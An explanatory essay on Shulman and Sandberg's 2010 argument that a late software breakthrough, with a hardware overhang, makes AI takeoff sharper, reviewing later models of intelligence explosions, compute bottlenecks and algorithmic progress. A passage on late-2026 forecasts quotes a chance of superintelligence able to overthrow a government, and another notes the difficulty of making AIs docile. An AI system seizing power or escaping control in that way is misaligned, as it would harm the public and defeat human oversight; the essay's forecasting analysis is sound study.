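# Shulman and Sandberg's "Software-Limited Singularity" and the Limits of Hardware Restraint

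## What did Shulman and Sandberg argue in 2010?

The software-limited singularity is a scenario in which cheap computers become powerful enough to run a human-level artificial intelligence (AI) well before anyone knows how to write the program. In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that AI would then arrive later than hardware trends suggest. They also argued that it would improve from roughly human ability to far beyond it much faster, because the machines to run many copies of it would already exist. If the program came early, they expected slower and more predictable improvement.

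Shulman was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They presented the argument on 6 October 2010 in Munich, at the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP10). Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), fills eight pages of the proceedings. The day after the talk, Sandberg explained the reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

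The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes the core sense of "singularity" to be an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can design a better machine, which can design a better one still, and so on. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a sharp takeoff is a short one.

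A shortage of either hardware or software could delay all this. AI is hardware-limited when the software is known or soon found but there is too little affordable compute, the computing power used to train, run or experiment on AI systems. It is software-limited when there is enough hardware but the ideas and algorithms are missing. The difference matters for hardware restraint, the attempt to slow or shape AI development by limiting the stock of AI chips or how people may use them.

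### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg started from an argument that other people had made. In the abstract Shulman and Sandberg attribute versions of it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It runs roughly like this:

1. Hardware will go on improving exponentially, so that within several decades more processing power than a human brain has will be cheap.
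2. Once that much power is cheap, somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

In Sandberg's version in the post, cheap human-level processors arrive by, for example, 2040, human-level AI follows within 30 years and leads to an intelligence explosion, and the explosion therefore comes by 2070. The version ending in 2060 has the same hardware date but allows two decades for writing software instead of three. The 2070 version leaves no gap between human-level AI and the explosion.

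Shulman and Sandberg were testing the argument, and neither date is their own forecast. The abstract ends with the line about 2060, so a reader who sees only the abstract can easily attribute that date to them, and some web pages contain that mistake. They concluded, without giving a date, that if an intelligence explosion happens, its speed depends on which shortage ends last.

Moravec (1998) had put numbers on the first premise in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (one MIPS is a million instructions per second). The brain is about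 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of this figure, but Moravec doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. The important date was therefore when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000. If the trend continued, that would happen in the 2020s.

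The estimate depends heavily on that one conversion factor, derived from a single piece of tissue, and other people's guesses differed enormously. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, describes a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Closing that gap would take about 66 years at one doubling every two years. Sandberg nonetheless called the first premise pretty plausible, and was amazed by the optimism of the semiconductor industry's latest roadmap.

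Sandberg was more guarded about the step from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion, calling it "moderately plausible". His reasons for thinking it plausible were that people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and that evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research, so AI could probably surpass them at it. Chalmers retells an argument about speed that Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level AIs take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop the process at some point. Applying the argument to intelligence also requires assuming that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing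 intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that this might be false. If a 10% gain produces only a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after, with gains continuing to halve, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began.

### The weak premise

Moravec used historical examples to support the remaining claim, that cheap hardware will soon bring the software. At 1 MIPS a vision program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS it could track complex grey patches well enough to guide a bomb, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces appeared past 100 MIPS. Moravec concluded that AI performance tends to improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines. But these are narrow tasks, for which somebody had a workable method once the machine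 was fast enough. The critics doubted that general intelligence is a task of that kind.

Sandberg names three of them: the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Chalmers. All three object that having a powerful computer doesn't mean knowing how to make it think. Chalmers wrote that "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware", that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that extrapolating hardware trends was therefore a poor way to predict when AI would arrive. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

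In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, even the enthusiastic inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed that sufficient hardware is necessary for human-level AI but does not guarantee it. He argued that software also improves exponentially, with programmers' productivity doubling about every six years, compared with about every year for the price-performance of processors. Over thirty years, those rates would multiply price-performance about a billion times and productivity 32 times. Programmers who write programs faster also may not know which program to write.

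By Sandberg's account, a sizeable part of the Munich talk was about whether the historical record supported the premise. Shulman and Sandberg found a link between hardware and AI performance. Faster machines had brought some impressive gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets and evolve new algorithms. The growth of the computing industry had also led more clever people to study computer science. In many fields, however, the link was weak, and better software often produced larger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved on anything like that scale.

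This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody has a scale for measuring how much more intelligent a program of 2010 was than one of 1970. If each step in ability needs ten times as much hardware as the step before, a billionfold increase allows only nine steps, so a field limited by hardware would also show slow visible progress. The observation that software often gave the larger jumps better supports Shulman and Sandberg's reading.

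On that reading, AI research suffers from serial bottlenecks, steps that must follow one another and so cannot go faster with more workers. Sandberg gives several reasons to expect them. The inventions that AI needs are very rare, and they do not come much faster now than they used to. The work is also hard to divide, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot outdo 1,000 people working for ten. Experiments take time to design and carry out, and researchers cannot move on until they have the results. If all this is right, algorithmic progress (improvement in software that lowers the compute needed for a given level of AI ability) will be slow and intermittent, and perhaps impossible to predict, however fast the hardware improves.

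### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

To draw a conclusion about the speed of takeoff, Sandberg also assumes that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware it runs on. More hardware may let the AI run faster or think more powerfully, or let more copies of it work at once. Greater effective intelligence makes for a bigger and faster intelligence explosion, so the speed of takeoff depends on how much spare hardware exists when the first human-level AI works.

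Shulman and Sandberg first consider the case in which the optimists about software are right and hardware is the limit. In that case, somebody builds a human-level AI about as soon as anyone can afford a large enough machine, such as the future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a very large American supercomputer then in development. The project is already near the limit of its budget and has little computing power left for more copies, so the AI population can grow only as new hardware arrives. At least at first, the intelligence explosion goes no faster than Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, or whatever trend replaces it.

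If the serial bottleneck holds, hardware keeps improving for years after it could first run a human-level AI, while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find the last one and the software is ready, far more computing power already exists than one human-level AI needs. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, defines the term in much the same way in *Hardware overhang* (2018) and contrasts it with the case in which the first powerful AI is very expensive and therefore stays rare. Anna Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, made the point in terms of speed, arguing that the hardware available when software-limited AI arrives might run it much faster than human pace.

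Vinge anticipated part of this argument in 1993. His essay's main forecast, greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, is based directly on the hardware trend. But he adds in an aside that the software will probably be tricky, with many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Vinge used this point to explain why sceptics would get good press for a while, whereas Shulman and Sandberg used it to draw conclusions about the takeoff.

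If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every *d* years, and the software arrives *t* years after a given budget could first have paid to run one AI, the same budget can then run 2^(*t*/*d*) copies. With a doubling every two years and a delay of 20 years, that is ten doublings, or 1,024 copies.

| Years since the budget could first run one AI | Copies if the software was ready at year 0 | Copies if the software is ready at year 20 |
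|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 0 |
| 18 | 512 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Both columns end at the same number (ignoring anything the AIs themselves do to speed things up), but only in the first have people had twenty years to live with a growing population of AIs. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If hardware per dollar doubles every three years, the same delay gives about 100 copies, and at the one-year doubling that Moravec saw in the late 1990s it gives about a million. The calculation also covers only one project's budget and the cost of running an AI, not of training it. Other people's hardware would add to the overhang if somebody could divert it.

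This is why Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. A smooth takeoff requires that the first AI use nearly all the hardware its makers can afford. But if AI is late because the software was hard, hardware will have become cheaper in the meantime, and the first AI will be cheap to run. Someone who expects a late, smooth takeoff therefore needs another reason for the delay. Hardware progress might stall, or the brain might be much harder to match than Moravec thought, as that minority at the 1992 workshop suspected. In either case, the first premise of the hardware argument is false, and AI is late because it is hardware-limited. Chalmers can't use either explanation because he blamed the delay on software. Someone who is pessimistic about software but accepts the rest of the argument should expect AI to arrive late and the takeoff to be fast.

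Sandberg considered the sharp case more dangerous. After decades of disappointing results, few people would expect a breakthrough, so most societies would be unprepared. There would be little time to make the AIs docile, and the advantage of being first would tempt projects to compromise on safety. An overhang could also build up before whole brain emulation, the close simulation of a particular brain on a computer. Sandberg expected hardware to be the main limit on emulation, but if neuroscience turned out to be the last missing piece, computing power would accumulate in the meantime. Most of the remedies in the post would narrow the gap between hardware and software, either by slowing hardware progress (deliberately slowing Moore's law, for example) or by speeding up software progress.

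## Does a late software breakthrough make takeoff faster?

Shulman and Sandberg inferred a sharp takeoff directly from spare hardware, arguing that progress can be very fast if there is enough hardware to run many AIs at once. This seems hard to reconcile with their reason for expecting the software to be late. If AI research is slow because 10,000 people working for one year cannot outdo 1,000 people working for ten, it isn't obvious why a thousand copies of an AI would achieve much more than one.

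Extra hardware can also be used to run faster or more able AIs, as Sandberg noted in *Why early singularities are softer*. An AI that thinks ten times as fast gets through a chain of dependent ideas in a tenth of the time, which can't be achieved by adding more slow AIs. Salamon listed high serial speed first among four reasons for expecting a rapid transition, ahead of copying. A more able AI might also need fewer failed attempts. But neither kind of AI can shorten an experiment that takes a week to run. If thinking takes up nine tenths of a research project and waiting for experiments takes up the rest, even infinitely fast AIs would finish it only ten times sooner. Speed may also be harder to increase than the number of copies, because one AI's thinking is a sequence of computations, and beyond some point only faster chips can shorten the time it takes.

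### What extra copies buy

Sandberg's claim about 10,000 people is also weaker than it sounds, because it can hold even when extra workers speed up research. Suppose research speed is proportional to the number of workers raised to some power λ. The claim then holds for any λ below 1. If λ is one half, speed grows with the square root of the workforce, so 10,000 people achieve in one year what 1,000 people achieve in about 3.2 years, rather than ten. Under the same rule, the 1,024 copies in the earlier example do research 32 times as fast as a single copy.

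But comparing against a single copy overstates the speedup, since the AI joins a field that already has people in it. If the project that builds it employs 1,000 researchers, then 1,024 copies of ordinary human speed and skill roughly double the workforce, and research goes about 1.4 times as fast. For research to go 32 times as fast, the project would need about a million copies.

The square-root rule also has no upper limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is unrealistic. Trammell, who heads economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find, install and test each improvement, usually over several rounds. How much research effort a field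 can use at one time depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools. A good simulator of the production line would be one such tool, because engineers could test many changes on it at once.

AI copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies also tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

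Growth after the jump depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual models of an intelligence explosion hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration. Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when the extra agents start duplicating work. Poor coordination would probably matter most after a late breakthrough, because the workforce would multiply before anyone had practice managing it.

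### The compute ceiling

Besides researchers, AI research needs compute for experiments. Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) model, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies one to AI research:

*Y* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is the labour of researchers, human or AI. Each equals 1 at the start. *ρ* measures how easily one input replaces the other. When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and *Y* approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/*ρ*). At *ρ* = −0.2 the ceiling is 2^5, or 32, however many AIs do the research and however clever they are. Forethought, a research organisation, rounds this to about 30 times the present speed. At *ρ* = 0 the formula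 becomes the square-root rule, which has no ceiling.

| Labour multiplied by | Speed at ρ = 0 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 23.6 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

A hardware overhang does little to raise this limit. In the software-limited case, researchers already had plenty of hardware for experiments before the breakthrough, and a chip that is running an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time. The overhang therefore mostly adds labour, unless someone also moves chips from other uses to experiments.

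Economists' estimates of *ρ* for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and Epoch AI has used −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas a takeoff would change it by orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually find methods that suit their new mix of inputs, and fast-thinking AIs might find such methods in days. AI researchers can also try an idea on a small model first or stop a failing experiment early, options with no real equivalent in factories.

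Another reason is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the input that was assumed to be fixed grows too. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen for ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck but weaker evidence against a mild one, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and may have hidden a partial shortage.

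Forethought's best guess is that *ρ* lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value within this range matters little early in a takeoff. But the table's results for those two values already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown 1,024-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this relationship in AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute each company used. They then estimated how a company's ratio of research compute to staff changes as staff become more expensive relative to compute. The percentage change in the ratio for each 1% change in relative price is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). There is a ceiling only if σ is below 1. Forethought's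 *ρ* of −0.2 corresponds to a σ of 0.83.

Their estimate of σ depends on which second input they use. With raw compute, σ is 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily. With the number of near-frontier experiments, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

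The specifications give different results because the price of compute fell while the size of an experiment grew. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if the two were good substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on the input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

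The data can't settle which view is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends only on changes in headcount. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they used a different method. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but in their model an explosion is plausible when σ is above 1 and implausible when it is below 1. Even 0.89 implies a high ceiling, roughly 300 times the starting speed if both inputs have equal weight.

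### From a jump to an explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, better software lets the same chips do more AI research, which produces still better software, so progress accelerates without extra hardware. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. A one-time jump in speed therefore leads to an explosion only if the added research more than offsets the growing difficulty. This depends on the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but slows down again after the jump if *r* is below 1.

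Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates this loop. The simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast as a human, a 900-fold increase in labour. Forethought assumes that software progress then becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, close to the 10 that the CES formula gives at *ρ* = −0.2. Its range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The simulations give about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into that time.

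The paper acknowledges that those percentages depend on small surveys and a good deal of guesswork. The simulation also sets *ρ* at zero, which means experiments never put a ceiling on progress. Forethought had judged a few months earlier that zero is probably a little too high.

Another weakness of such models is that they treat research labour as a single quantity, in which enough weak researchers add up to an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can perform) from capability (the share of research tasks it can perform). People have to do the remaining tasks,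 which limits how fast research as a whole can go.

The research tasks that AI can't do limit how much a hardware overhang can speed up research. With Tadepalli's central value for how easily one task can substitute for another, an AI that can do half of all research tasks raises research capacity at most sixfold, even on unlimited hardware, and one that can do 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. Shulman and Sandberg imagined a final insight that completes a human-level AI, which could then use the whole overhang at once. If AI instead masters research tasks a few at a time, it uses the overhang in stages and the takeoff is less abrupt.

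In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, because efficiency has grown barely faster than the research workforce that produces it. The 95% range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations with randomly drawn inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so even an efficiency return well above 1 would not answer the question that Whitfill and Wu raised.

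### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate for a long period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad starts from the premise that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. That is fair, but the argument from overhang needs only a weaker claim, because a takeoff that packed ten years of progress into one and then stalled would still catch most societies unprepared.

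Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, for instance, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. AI researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out regardless of who makes them. The models above already include this effect, however. Each gain in efficiency would increase the number of AI researchers, which did not happen with chip engineers when chips improved, and *r* measures whether that number would grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty.

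Two further objections are that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that physical constraints such as energy and the size of atoms will slow it. The time it takes to build mines, factories and power stations is mainly a reason to doubt explosive growth in hardware, but an overhang consists of hardware that people have already built. For software, Thorstad worries that today's algorithms may already be near the best achievable. Forethought assumes that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, starting from AI that can automate research, but admits that much of this range is guesswork.

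The remaining objection is to Sandberg's assumption that effective intelligence is proportional to hardware. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. This is a good reason to expect disappointing returns from bigger AIs. It matters less for running more copies of an AI, because doubling the hardware doubles the number of copies, and λ and *ρ* already describe how much of their work is wasted. Thorstad also points out that decades of hardware growth produced no intelligence explosion, but nobody had a human-level AI to run on the hardware then.

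### Spare hardware after an early breakthrough

Shulman and Sandberg's case for a smooth takeoff after an early breakthrough assumes that the first AI leaves little spare hardware. That follows if running the AI takes more hardware than training it. But modern models need more hardware for training, the long computation that produces the finished model. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train, but only a few to run.

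Suppose a company trains the first human-level AI on 100,000 chips, the most it can afford, and each running copy needs eight. When training ends, those chips can run 12,500 copies. So an overhang can exist immediately, even if hardware was the limit until then.

A late breakthrough still makes takeoff faster than an early one. Suppose the company has 1,000 human researchers, the copies work at human speed, and experiments run on other chips. Under the square-root rule, an early breakthrough that runs 12,500 copies makes research about 3.7 times as fast. If the breakthrough comes 20 years later, the same budget buys 1,024 times as much computing power and runs 12.8 million copies, which make research about 113 times as fast. With *ρ* at −0.2, the speedups are about 3 and 16 times, so a low compute ceiling shrinks the difference between the two cases. Faster or more able copies would speed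 up research in both.

With current methods, training a model takes much more compute than running a copy of it, but Barnett notes that future developments might blur this difference. If the first human-level AI needed many chips and long reasoning to perform at that level, fewer copies could run on the hardware that trained it. The company would also need some of its chips to serve customers and train the next model.

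### The disagreement in late 2026

Forecasters now disagree mainly about how long the software loop can run. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50%. Erdil said their biggest difference was how far each believed in a software-only singularity, another name for the software intelligence explosion. He thought there was too little evidence to be highly confident that the loop would last for many orders of magnitude. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects the remaining weaknesses of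 AI systems to disappear quickly after that.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is also near the fast end. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

Patel recently moved towards the fast end too. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI now excels, where persistence and a talent for connecting known ideas solve one well-defined problem after another. Patel also reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. If so, at least one major insight was delayed by a lack of people searching for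 it and not by the need for some earlier step, which counts against a strict serial bottleneck. The comparison with mathematics does less to rule out a compute bottleneck, since checking a proof takes little compute and testing an idea about training can require a large experiment. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects a single year to bring as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so the forecast falls between Forethought's two thresholds.

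Patel reports that the AI evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its use of AI. But a doubling is too small to distinguish the forecasts. In the CES model, doubling the speed of progress takes 4 times the labour at *ρ* = 0, about 4.5 times at −0.2 and about 5 times at −0.4, and the three curves separate clearly only at much larger multiples.

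## Has software or hardware been the limit on AI?

Sixteen years after the Munich talk, the record fits either of Shulman and Sandberg's two cases, depending on which hardware one counts. The clusters that train today's leading models far exceed Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second for the brain, and companies had such clusters before anyone had human-level software. By this measure, AI has been software-limited.

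But Moravec's figure covers the compute needed to run an AI, not to train one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the training compute of a notable model in 2023 at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations (single steps of arithmetic). If one instruction counts as one operation, Moravec's brain-equivalent computer would need about four years to perform them. They estimate that matching the model's performance with 2012 methods would have taken about 3,360 times as much compute, or some 14,000 years on the same computer. Better methods and more hardware were both necessary, and it is hard to work out how much each contributed.

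### How fast software improves

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the fall in training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If last year's methods needed 10^24 operations to reach some test score and this year's need 2 × 10^23, the gain is 5-fold. Companies rarely train the same model with old and new methods and publish the comparison, so most estimates compare different models from different years. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

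The low end comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of past language models and found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or rose 2.8-fold a year. Newer models had both better algorithms and more compute, so a statistical fit can easily attribute gains from one to the other. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the estimated total gain by a factor of about ten.

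Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a middling figure from test scores. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models master them, so the paper links 38 tests and 179 models on a single scale. A model's predicted score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, and models that took several of the same tests tie the scale together. The next step relates ability *C* to training compute *F*:

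*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much ability increases with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, the paper compares models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation used a single training recipe. The average value of *k* is 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

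The estimated annual gain from algorithms depends heavily on *k*, because *k* appears in an exponent. If more compute adds little ability, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. The slope from LLaMA 2 gives a 4-fold annual gain, and the slope from LLaMA 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain, with a confidence interval that reaches 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1 to 50. Their central estimate rises from 6 to 9 if they track the models with the best algorithms for their compute instead of the most capable models.

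By a rough estimate from the same numbers, software accounts for a little over half of the progress in AI. Ability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed. But the range for the software part is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the total.

### Gains that grow with scale

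The equation and the estimate both assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to test this assumption. Gundlach and colleagues tested it and found that it was false for the most important innovation.

They began with a small transformer and swapped out its components one at a time, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older kind of network) to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test, such as better training data, brings the total to about 76-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found a 22,000-fold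 gain for 2012 to 2023.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The avoidable part of the prediction error falls as a power of compute in both designs, but faster in transformers. If this error is proportional to *C*^(−*α*) for an LSTM and *C*^(−*β*) for a transformer, the transformer's advantage, meaning how many times more compute the LSTM needs to reach the same error, grows as *C*^(*β*/*α* − 1). If *β* is a third larger than *α*, each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the advantage. In the experiments the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy error target and 29-fold at a harder one, and extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives about 77-fold. A modern transformer and an early one improved with scale at nearly the same rate.

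The other innovation whose value depends on scale is a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any budget increase on a bigger model. Two years later, researchers working on the Chinchilla model found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 rule wasted little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

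| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's rule for dividing the budget | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be compared as logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, and the transformer alone for 72%.

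This is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by 2023 standards. The two changes still account for most of the gains if the difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, but better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better than these did. The experiments also did not test changes in training data, which may be a serious omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which supports the finding that software progress at small scale has been slow. However, the study covers only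 public methods, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.

They also argue that saving compute was never the main use of model research. Much of the research went into making large training runs possible, because they break down in ways that small ones don't.

If this is right, the software and hardware limits on AI overlap. Someone who invented the transformer in 2010 would have gained much less from it than users did in 2023, and might have dropped it. An idea can be missing because nobody yet has a computer big enough to show its value. A limit on compute would then also slow software progress, by shrinking the gains from known methods and hiding new ones that look mediocre in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues include regulation among the limits that could have this effect. Scale dependence also makes the late breakthrough Shulman and Sandberg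 describe somewhat more abrupt, because an idea found when compute is already plentiful gives its large gains at once.

Measured progress can even be an artefact of the baseline chosen for comparison. For example, a series of transformers might all use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text, with each model given more compute than the last. Their efficiency would grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of ordinary transformers.

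In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought (2026) agrees that this weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, in which compute stays roughly fixed. The reason he gives is that past estimates of *r*, the returns to research, include gains that came from scaling up after a method was discovered. But the error is smaller when the estimate covers a shorter period. In an invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 on three times the compute of its 2025 model, and the new methods appear to be about 3 times as efficient. Tested at the 2025 budget, they are 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that AI companies make comparisons over such short periods, and that the effect on *r* is therefore small.

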